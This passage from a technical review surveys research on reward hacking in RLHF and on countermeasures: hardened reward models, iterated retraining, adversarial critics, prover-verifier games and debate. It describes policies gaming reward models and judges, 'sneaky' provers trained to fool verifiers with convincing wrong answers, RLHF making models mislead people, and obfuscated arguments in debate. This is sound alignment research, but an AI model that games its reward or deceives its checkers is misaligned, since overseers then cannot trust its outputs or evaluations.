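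They tested both ideas on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had no gold reward model, so they looked for hacking in three ways. They had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with the starting model's throughout training, and treated a falling win rate as a sign of hacking. They also had GPT-4 flag answers that were overcautious, off-target or repetitive, and they counted answers whose distance *D* was improbably large. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate fell markedly late in training. With InfoRM, it stayed fairly steady on prompts about helpfulness but still fell slightly on prompts that test harmlessness. The distance penalty corrected most of that drop.

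The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. For Llama2-7B on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answer 58.5% of the time and the ordinary policy's 13.9%, with the rest ties. But on harmlessness prompts, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty was much harder to beat. InfoRM alone lost to it for Qwen2.5-7B (29.7% wins, 37.8% losses) and roughly tied for Llama3-8B. InfoRM beat it for all four models only with the distance penalty added. The count of outliers is the weakest of the three measures, because the penalty suppresses outliers directly, whether or not the answers improve. The other two rely on GPT-4, and Liu and colleagues' invented-rule trick shows that a policy can fool even a strong judge.

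On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, InfoRM raised the reward model's accuracy from 40.6% to 46.9% for Llama2-7B, but only from 53.9% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. This accuracy measures how often the reward model favours correct answers. Miao and colleagues did not test whether the policies became more honest.

Adversarial training takes a different approach: it searches for answers that the reward model overrates and teaches it to score them lower. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to do the searching. Their attacker works with two reward models, the target *R*₁ and a second one, *R*₂. As long as its answer scores above the average for that prompt on *R*₁, the attacker earns

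$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

and otherwise it earns much less. With λ set between 8 and 12, the best strategy is to find answers that *R*₁ likes and *R*₂ rates as terrible.

The attacker found faults in leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter model gave overly high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the largest model had scored the worse answer higher in 79% of the attacker's pairs, compared with 18% when Bukharin and colleagues overtrained a policy against the same model.

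They then paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with ordinary answers marked as better, added the pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the hardened model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. Judge models and another reward model measured that improvement, so it is evidence about general quality. In a simulation with a gold reward model, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and more gradually. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

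Nobody labelled the 1,000 pairs by hand. Instead, the method assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree sharply about it. This held well for the attacker's answers in the simulation, where disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score, but the correlation was only −0.05 for ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when both reward models make the same mistake. If both overrate flattery because the labellers did, a flattering answer earns the attacker no reward and never enters the new data.

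Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used simpler attacks but more kinds of them. They edited answers with typos and shuffled words, swapped tokens that the model's own gradients pointed to, inserted unrelated sentences, and slightly shifted the numbers that represent each word inside the model. For the text edits and insertions, training added a penalty whenever an altered answer *y′* outscored the original *y*, in essence

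$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

To test the result, they edited rejected answers to 100 prompts up to 512 times each, trying to raise their scores above the preferred answer's. In a separate test, they inserted sentences into preferred answers and counted any rise in score as a success.

| Attack | Success against the ordinary reward model | Success after combined training |
|---|---|---|
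| Typos and shuffled words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The hardened model was almost as vulnerable as before to the plausible word swaps, which its training did not include. The attack did need more edits, 83 on average instead of 49. This matters because a policy in reinforcement learning isn't limited to the attacks that developers thought of.

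Policies trained against hardened reward models did slightly better than those trained against ordinary ones. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against both kinds, and Gemini 3 Flash compared their answers. With a weak KL penalty, it preferred the policy from the medium-strength hardened model 46.3% of the time and the policy from the ordinary model 42.6%. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These figures measure a judge's preferences, not correctness or honesty. The hardened models' policies also stayed closer to the starting model. Tamber and colleagues read these results as signs of reduced reward hacking, but they didn't count hacked answers, and a smaller KL divergence can also mean that a policy learned less.

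### Retraining between rounds

Hardening a reward model still depends on guessing what the policy will do, whereas retraining uses what the policy did. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, brought retraining to language-model assistants by updating their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), this helps because the first reward model learned from few answers that deserved a high score.

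Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured what each round adds. Following Gao and colleagues' design, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million and 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model marked the better answer in each pair, and a new proxy was trained on the labels. The policy then trained against that proxy for 6,000 steps.

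In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence when each round's policy started from the initial model. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the mismatch between the proxy's scores and the gold model's grew again once the policy had moved far from the answers in the latest data. Because a retrained reward model is frozen until the next round, the policy can still overoptimise against it, though less than before.

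Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A proxy trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the first-round collapse, even though it had no more data than the first proxy, so the benefit of fresh comparisons comes not only from having more data. Averaging the old and new reward models did no better than using the newest one, although combinations of the larger proxies came closer to matching the results from pooling the data.

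Retraining the reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already overoptimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, training failed to recover from early overoptimisation, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's outputs becoming less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to reward. Starting each round partway between the last policy and the model it started from gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original model every round was safest, but it discarded whatever the policy had learned.

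Keeping all the data means that each new proxy trains on more comparisons than the last. With 1,000 new comparisons per round, the four proxies train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 if each uses only the newest. The labels were cheap here because a model supplied them, but *RLHF Deciphered* calls collecting them from people expensive and slow. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the first round of training an agent on a single task, building a tower, used 55,000 episodes with human feedback. An assistant that answers questions on every subject needs labels for far more than one task, though comparing two short answers may take less work than giving feedback on an episode.

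The gold model's labels were also right by definition, so Wolf and colleagues' results show what retraining achieves with a perfect labeller. The results concern simulated preferences rather than correctness or honesty.

### Updating at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and the scorer in the same training step, with no wait between rounds. It trains them on mathematics problems with known answers. The scorer, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, uses the question and the reference answer to estimate whether the policy's answer is correct.

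The program Math-Verify can check answers against a reference, but it has trouble with unexpected formats. In a test on 1,098 answers, 549 of them correct, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. Its precision was 96%, but its recall was only 63%. Hong and colleagues therefore used it only to identify correct answers, where it is reliable, and let the scorer reward the policy.

At each step the policy writes 16 answers to a question. The scorer grades them, and the policy shifts toward the ones that score above the group's average. The system then picks at random one answer that Math-Verify accepts, which becomes the positive example. To make a negative example, an assistant model rewrites that answer so that its reasoning ends in a wrong result. Math-Verify checks the rewrite, and the assistant tries again if the program still accepts it. Finally, the scorer trains to widen the gap between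 the two, using the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{pos}}) - r(y_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

The negative example shares much of the positive one's style, so the scorer can't easily tell them apart by style alone. That may be why the updates work, although Hong and colleagues didn't isolate this effect.

The negative labels are less reliable than the positive ones. In the same test, 204 of the 738 answers that Math-Verify rejected (28%) were correct. The instruction to produce a wrong result should make such errors much rarer among the rewrites, but Math-Verify's high precision on accepted answers doesn't guarantee this. The procedure also skips the scorer's update for any question where it can't build a pair, such as when all 16 answers exploit the scorer and none is correct.

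The experiments compared the average accuracy of three setups on five mathematics tests: this system, the same scorer left frozen, and Math-Verify as the only reward.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen scorer | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Scorer updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

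(Hong and colleagues print averages of 54.9% for the untrained Qwen model and 38.9% for its frozen-scorer run, but the individual test scores they list give 54.6% and 29.2%.)

With a frozen scorer, rewards jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum, around step 120, while the policy's accuracy on one of the tests dropped. When the scorer was updated during training, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept rising. Yet the updated scorer's accuracy on a fixed benchmark barely moved from 89.7%. As with Liu and colleagues' judges, a standard accuracy test would not have shown how easily a policy could exploit the scorer.

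Using the updated scorer beat using Math-Verify alone by only about half a percentage point on each model, so where a dependable checker exists, most of the benefit is available without a learned scorer. The comparison with the frozen scorer also can't separate the effect of updating the scorer from the effect of Math-Verify's checks, because only the updated scorer receives information from Math-Verify during training. All of these results measure correctness.

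### Where the new labels come from

Retraining moves a reward model toward its labels, whether they are right or wrong. Let Δ be the score of one answer minus the score of another, and let *q* be the share of labels that mark the first as better. With the usual training loss *L*,

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - q$$

Training lowers the loss, so it shrinks the first answer's lead when this slope is positive and widens it when the slope is negative. The lead stops changing when σ(Δ) equals *q*.

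Suppose a reward model scores an answer that says Einstein was born in New York one point higher than an answer that says Ulm. The score difference Δ is then 1, so σ(Δ) is 0.73. The effect of retraining depends on who supplies the labels.

| Source of the label | *q* | Slope | Effect on New York's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the answer | 0 | 0.73 | shrinks, then reverses |
| The reward model, choosing at random with its own probabilities | 0.73 | 0 | no change on average |
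| The reward model, always choosing its higher-scoring answer | 1 | −0.27 | grows |

A reward model that labels its own data therefore cannot correct this mistake. At best, its errors stay the same on average, varying randomly from batch to batch without correction, and at worst it becomes more confident in them. Using the policy as the labeller helps only if the policy's judgments are more accurate than the reward model's. If the policy has wrongly learned that Einstein was born in New York, it will give that answer and then label it correct.

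Occasional random mistakes do much less damage. If a labeller who knows the answer mistakenly prefers New York 20% of the time, *q* is 0.2 and training settles with Ulm 1.4 points ahead. But if an account of a New York childhood convinces 60% of labellers, training settles with New York 0.4 points ahead. Weekly human feedback is vulnerable to this problem because RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

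The formula predicts this drift, but none of the experiments above tested it, because none let a scorer grade its own new training data. Machine-made labels can still be informative, as long as they draw on information beyond the scorer's existing judgments, such as a reference answer or a deliberate alteration. In Cooper, for example, the spoiled answer is known because the assistant altered it deliberately, and a checker confirms the original. Wolf and colleagues also mention an earlier scheme that retrained an evaluator on synthetic preferences and improved its benchmark score, though it didn't examine overoptimisation.

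Math-Verify's labels also don't show what the policy believed, so a scorer updated on them can learn to reward correct answers without learning to penalise guesses stated with certainty.

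## Critics whose objections are checked against evidence

A critic has to name a particular fault, which is often small enough to look up, while a reward model returns only a number, however often developers retrain it. *RLAC* (*Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic*) bases a training method on this difference. It came out in November 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

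### From every requirement to the weakest one

A good biography has to meet many requirements at once, because each of its claims should be true. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of requirements for a prompt *x*, and let *R*(*x*, *y*, *c*) be 1 if answer *y* meets requirement *c* and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal policy meets all of them as often as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\prod_{c\in C(x)} R(x,y,c)\Big]$$

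Every factor is 0 or 1, so the product always equals the smallest factor:

$$\prod_{c\in C(x)} R(x,y,c) \;=\; \min_{c\in C(x)} R(x,y,c)$$

If a biography makes 30 claims and one is false, both sides are 0. Written as a minimum, the problem needs only that one claim, and whoever finds it can ignore the other 29. The critic's job is to find it. Let κ be a critic that reads the prompt and the answer and picks a requirement to test. The problem becomes a game:

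$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;c\sim\kappa(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

An average over the critic's choices can't be lower than the smallest value, and a critic that picks a false claim whenever there is one reaches that value. With such a critic, the game has the same solution as the original problem.

Real critics miss some errors, so a flawed biography can still earn a reward. If a critic finds a false claim in it with probability *h*, the biography earns 1 − *h* on average, compared with 0 from a perfect critic. A critic that picked claims at random would succeed as often as claims are false, so the average reward would equal the biography's factual precision, such as 0.9 if 90% of its claims are true. Training the critic therefore makes the reward stricter, moving it from something like a percentage mark towards a rule that one error fails the whole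 answer.

### One biography through one round

*RLAC* trained a policy to write biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. In each round, the policy wrote 10 biographies of each person, and the critic raised 4 objections to each one. The policy and the critic started as copies of the same model.

One of the printed examples is an eight-sentence biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. Before training, the critic objected to sentence 1, denying its claim that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected to sentence 6, which calls her the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, because the prayer she led took place in a church hall in New York.

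Suppose the critic raises both objections in the same round. Each sentence contains the disputed claim, so the outcome depends on whether Wikipedia supports it. If Wikipedia supports sentence 1, that objection earns the critic 0. If it contradicts the claim about the mosque in sentence 6, that objection earns the critic 1 and the biography fails, because a biography passes only if no objection to it holds up.

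The policy then learns from pairs of biographies of the same person, where *y*⁺ passed and *y*⁻ failed. Training lowers the direct preference optimisation loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

which falls as the policy makes *y*⁺ more likely and *y*⁻ less likely than the reference model does. The algorithm moves the reference model forward each round, so it doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. If 3 of the 10 Wadud biographies pass, they can form up to 21 pairs with the 7 that fail. If all 10 pass or all 10 fail, there are no pairs and the policy learns nothing from her.

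The critic trains with the same loss on pairs of objections. Here the objection to sentence 6 would be preferred and the objection to sentence 1 rejected. The policy is trained only on which biographies passed, not on the objections, so it probably takes many pairs of biographies for training to separate a false claim from the other differences between two texts.

### Results on biographies

The experimenters compared this checked critic with two other ways of rewarding the same models. FactTune-FS rewards a biography according to FactScore's checks of all its claims. ArmoRM, a frozen reward model, scores the whole text without checking its claims. The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies, with claims counted per biography.

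| Model | Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Factual precision | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | ArmoRM | 21.02 | 10.02 | 0.677 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | FactTune-FS | 20.65 | 5.99 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
| Qwen3-4B | checked critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
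| Qwen3-8B | FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Qwen3-8B | checked critic | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

With the checked critic, Qwen3-8B has a precision of 24.33 / 27.36, or 0.889. With FactTune-FS, it makes slightly more correct claims, so the critic's lead on this model comes from fewer errors in text that makes fewer claims overall.

The methods ranked in the same order on four-sentence biographies, but the two that use the validator were closer together, scoring 0.776 and 0.754 with Qwen3-4B and 0.796 and 0.786 with Qwen3-8B. ArmoRM lowered Qwen3-8B's precision from 0.696 to 0.654.

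The design saves validator calls because it checks a fixed number of objections per biography, however long the biography is. With 120 people, 10 biographies each and 4 objections per biography, a round takes 4,800 calls, so 16 rounds take 76,800. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims, so checking every claim would take around 36,000 calls a round. These counts leave out the computing needed to train and run the critic, a second model as large as the policy.

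The critic may produce more accurate policies than exhaustive checking, but this is less certain. Three repetitions of the eight-sentence test on Qwen3-4B gave an average precision of 0.831 with the critic and 0.793 with FactTune-FS, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016. This gap looks real, but it comes from very few runs. The gap of 0.010 on four-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B is smaller than this run-to-run variation and could easily be due to chance.

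Checking every claim might give a worse signal, because splitting a text into claims produces near-duplicates. One sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor can yield separate claims, such as that he is a singer, an actor, a Hong Kong singer and a Hong Kong actor, and each counts towards the score. One mistake about him could therefore count several times, while a mistake in a plainer sentence counts once.

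In the Qwen3-8B run, precision first dipped from 0.653 to 0.641 because the untrained critic often raised minor or mistaken objections. Precision then climbed steadily and passed 0.84 after about 67,000 validator calls, while FactTune-FS needed 368,000 to reach that level. With ArmoRM as the reward model, KL divergence grew without a matching gain in precision, which the experimenters interpreted as reward hacking.

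The comparison with ArmoRM is less even than it looks in the table. FactScore measures precision in the final test, but it also supplied the validator during training. Policies trained with the critic or with FactTune-FS had many rounds to adapt to FactScore, including any mistakes it makes, while ArmoRM's policies had none. Errors shared by the validator and the final test could therefore hide some reward hacking, as shared errors did with Liu and colleagues' gold judge. Checking a sample of the biographies by hand would show how much of the gain is real.

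All of these figures measure correctness. Nobody tested whether the policies believed the claims they stopped making.

### Medical answers and programs

The experimenters repeated the test on 170 common medical conditions, again training on 120 and testing on 50. Qwen3-4B already scored 0.909 before training. The checked critic raised the score to 0.955 and cut incorrect claims per answer from 3.38 to 1.67. FactTune-FS reached 0.945 with nearly seven times as many checks.

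Programs are harder to check exhaustively because nobody can list every input that might break one. Here the critic's objection is a single test input. The validator runs it through a reference solution and the policy's program, and the objection succeeds if the outputs differ. In one example, the policy wrote a function for resizing a drawing canvas. The untrained critic tried an empty canvas, which the program handled. After training, the critic tried enlarging a filled two-by-two canvas to three by three, and the program returned a blank canvas because it had discarded the drawing.

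Training with the critic raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base across five families of coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2. Training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 52.3, and training against a frozen reward model lowered it to 49.1. The instruction-tuned version scored 55.1 before training, 56.6 with the critic, 55.9 with fixed tests and 55.3 with the reward model. The differences are modest, but the critic's runs used about 2,000 problems, compared with 22,000 for the other methods, and executed 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for fixed-test training.

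### What happens when the validator is wrong

To test how much depends on the validator, the experimenters replaced its verdicts with random ones and trained Qwen3-4B again. Precision ended at 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619, and incorrect claims rose from 12.08 to 12.83. Freezing the critic while keeping a working validator produced about the same precision as full training but fewer correct claims.

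Random verdicts are the extreme case. Suppose instead that the validator gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whatever the claim. A true claim then earns the policy 1 − ε on average and a false one earns ε, so the advantage of telling the truth is

$$(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon = 1-2\varepsilon$$

An error rate of 10% leaves 80% of the advantage intact. The advantage disappears only at 50%, the rate the experiment tested. The coding runs are consistent with this. The dataset contained no reference solutions, so the experimenters had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. Some of those tests were faulty, but the policy still improved. It improved about as much (to 56.5) with reference solutions from GPT-4o.

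The formula assumes that the validator is equally likely to misjudge any claim, but its mistakes may have a pattern. If it rejects true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, the critic earns rewards by attacking those claims, and the policy learns to leave them out. Training the critic makes this worse, because a critic learning which objections succeed will also find the validator's systematic errors. The random-verdict test can't detect this problem, because random verdicts have no pattern for the critic to learn.

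### Prover-verifier games

An older design from OpenAI also checks an adversary's output against known answers, but the adversary's job is to deceive. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model to write solutions to mathematics problems that a weaker reader can check. A strong policy, called the prover, writes the solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct, so it serves as a reward model that the experimenters retrain every round. The prompt tells the prover either to be helpful and write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or to be sneaky and write wrong ones that convince it.

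The game is meant to achieve two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game has a stable outcome if and only if both properties hold. The proof assumes that the policy can be any function, so it guarantees nothing about real networks.

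Each round starts by training a new verifier on solutions from the original policy and the policies of earlier rounds. Half of these solutions are correct, and the labels come from comparing final answers to known ones. The policy then trains on a separate set of problems. It writes a batch of solutions for each problem, and the experimenters subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. A solution above the average gets the difference as its reward if it is correct or incorrect as the role requires, and the negative of the difference otherwise. This made-up batch of four solutions has an average score of 0.5.

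| Solution | Verifier's score | Margin | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, convincing | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| wrong, convincing | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| correct, unconvincing | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| wrong, unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful policy gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't check. The next verifier trains on the sneaky policy's wrong solutions that fooled the previous one, now labeled "wrong", so the same trick rarely works again. Bukharin and colleagues used a similar loop to make reward models more robust, but they had no answer key to determine which answers were bad.

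The sneaky policy's tricks became subtler over successive rounds. Both OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) and the paper use a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky policy gave 5 × 9 as 36. By round 3, it multiplied correctly but made Shawna five times Aliya's age and got 75.

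Verifiers of intermediate size also became harder to fool over successive rounds. New sneaky policies, trained separately to test them, needed more steps to beat the later verifiers. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the policy's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the policy did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky policy can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

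#### Accuracy and human checking

People had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right, and they could judge the starting model's solutions well. After training for correct answers alone, the policy solved far more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging them. Solutions from the prover-verifier game ended up as easy to judge as the starting model's, but the policy kept only about half of the accuracy gain. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost half a legibility tax.

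These tests measure correctness and people's ability to detect it. They don't directly measure belief, but they bear on honesty more than a benchmark score does, because a policy whose mistakes are easy to see has less room to mislead. Ordinary RLHF can make mistakes harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after RLHF. A drawback of the game is that one network plays both roles, so the finished policy has also practised writing convincing falsehoods whenever a prompt asks for them.

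It is hard to say how much the sneaky role contributes. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded only the verifier's score, while still retraining the verifier each round on labelled solutions. The policy took longer to overoptimise in later rounds, much as in Wolf and colleagues' retraining experiments, but people became no better at judging its solutions. That comparison and the finding that people increasingly failed to spot the sneaky policy's errors both come from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

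A different variant gave a fixed penalty to any solution whose correctness didn't suit the role, however convincing the solution was. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly drifted into different styles, which a very small model could tell apart. Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. The sneaky policy did not become consistently slower at fooling the verifier.

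#### Separating the solver from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might shrink if one model found the answer and another wrote it up. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, only for correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

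On grade-school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached only 22.3%. This suggests a much larger loss of accuracy than the original results, which they cite as 60% against 80% for correctness-only training. They acknowledge that their version didn't let the policy reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the shortfall. Translation may avoid the loss of accuracy, but nobody has measured how much easier the translated solutions are to check. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, and their claim that the translations are easier to check rests on reading samples.

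Faithfulness in this sense is nearly a part of honesty, because the translator has to report the answer the solver reached. It doesn't have to report how the solver reached it, so a tidy proof may have little to do with the original working. The reward also does little to stop the translator from making a wrong answer persuasive. When the solver is wrong, a translation with a below-average verifier score earns −2, while one with an above-average score is penalised by the number of standard deviations it is above the average. With four translations per batch, that penalty can't exceed about 1.7, so a persuasive version of a wrong answer is always penalised less than an unpersuasive one.

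### Where a check exists

Every verdict in these systems ultimately comes from a source outside the models, either a Wikipedia article, a reference program or an answer key. The finished policy answers new questions without these checks, but each training question needs one, so the method can cover only subjects where such a source is available.

Checking a critic's objection requires less information than RLVR, which needs a known answer to the whole question. The critic picks out one claim of a few words from a biography, and an encyclopedia can often show whether that claim is true. Prover-verifier games are also more limited than a checked critic, because they need a known final answer to every training problem.

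*RLAC* says its method should extend to scientific writing and stories. A scientific claim may have a source to check it against, but there is no such source for an objection that a story's ending feels unearned or that a piece of career advice understates the risks. A developer could ask a language model to rule on these objections, but they would then be decided by the model's judgment instead of being checked against evidence.

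Kirchner and colleagues hope that habits learned on questions with known answers will carry over to questions without known answers. They trained on one dataset of school mathematics, so they couldn't test this.

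## Why an opponent might make honesty the winning strategy

Career advice and long legal contracts have no answer key, so a validator can't check whether a critic's objection is correct. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI proposed a debate method that relies on competition instead. They hoped that telling the truth would be the easier way to win.

### The game

Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, then the judge picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

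OpenAI's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. A liar has to keep its story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to show only one flaw. If the claim is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. OpenAI treated the claim as a hypothesis to settle by experiment.

"AI Safety via Debate" included an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network, identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels chosen at random. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. In those debates the liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer, accuracy was 74.4%. The experiment measured correctness, and it showed that truth had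 an advantage in a game where all the evidence was genuine, since the debaters could not fake a pixel.

### Splitting a claim until someone can check it

Debate could also let a weak judge settle questions far beyond its ability. Suppose the policy claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't count them all. In OpenAI's procedure, the policy has to divide its total between the two halves of the range. At least one half must then have a false count, and the critic picks it. The policy divides that count the same way, and the process repeats until one number is left, which the judge can test.

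| Range in dispute | Policy's count | True count | How the policy divides its count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 0–49, 11 in 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 88–93, 2 in 94–99 |
| 94–99 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 94–96, 1 in 97–99 |
| 94–96 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 94, 1 in 95–96 |
| 95–96 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 95, 0 in 96 |
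| 95 | 1 | 0 | none: the judge finds that 95 = 5 × 19 |

A policy that said 25 could answer truthfully at every step, so the critic would have no false answer to pick. The method also works when there are too many numbers for any computer to go through one by one. Counting the primes below 10¹⁰⁰ this way takes about 330 halvings.

The general result comes from computational complexity theory. A polynomial-time judge is a procedure whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If *H* is such a judge and *q* the question, a debate of *n* statements between perfect players decides whether

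$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1$$

In words, the policy can open with a statement *x*₀ and then respond to whatever the critic says so that the judge eventually accepts. Without any statements, the judge can answer only questions it can work out alone, but a single statement lets it confirm answers it could not have found. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

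The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For any question that a circuit of a million logic gates can answer, 23 bits are enough.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly. OpenAI acknowledged that no practical system would do so, and could only hope that nearly perfect debaters would still try to be honest and would only occasionally miss an argument.

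The judge must also get the last step right, despite the human biases OpenAI warned about, and must be able to see the deciding fact. For example, two debaters can't settle how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

Most of the later problems came from the further assumption that the critic can find the flaw. In the prime-counting example, the critic has to know the true count for each half. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than writing the argument.

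In this theory, an honest debater is one that gives correct answers and follows the prescribed strategy. The theorems are therefore about correctness, as human judgement defines it. They apply to honesty only if the debaters know the truth, since a debater that sincerely believed a wrong answer would also lose.

### Obfuscated arguments

OpenAI had people play an informal version of the game, in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Lying proved extremely difficult. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported less encouraging results from people debating physics problems. They had found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions, but not for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

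A critic can know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that it has factors. A dishonest policy says it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't tell which. If it always could, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, which would solve a problem believed to be intractable. It can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct proof.

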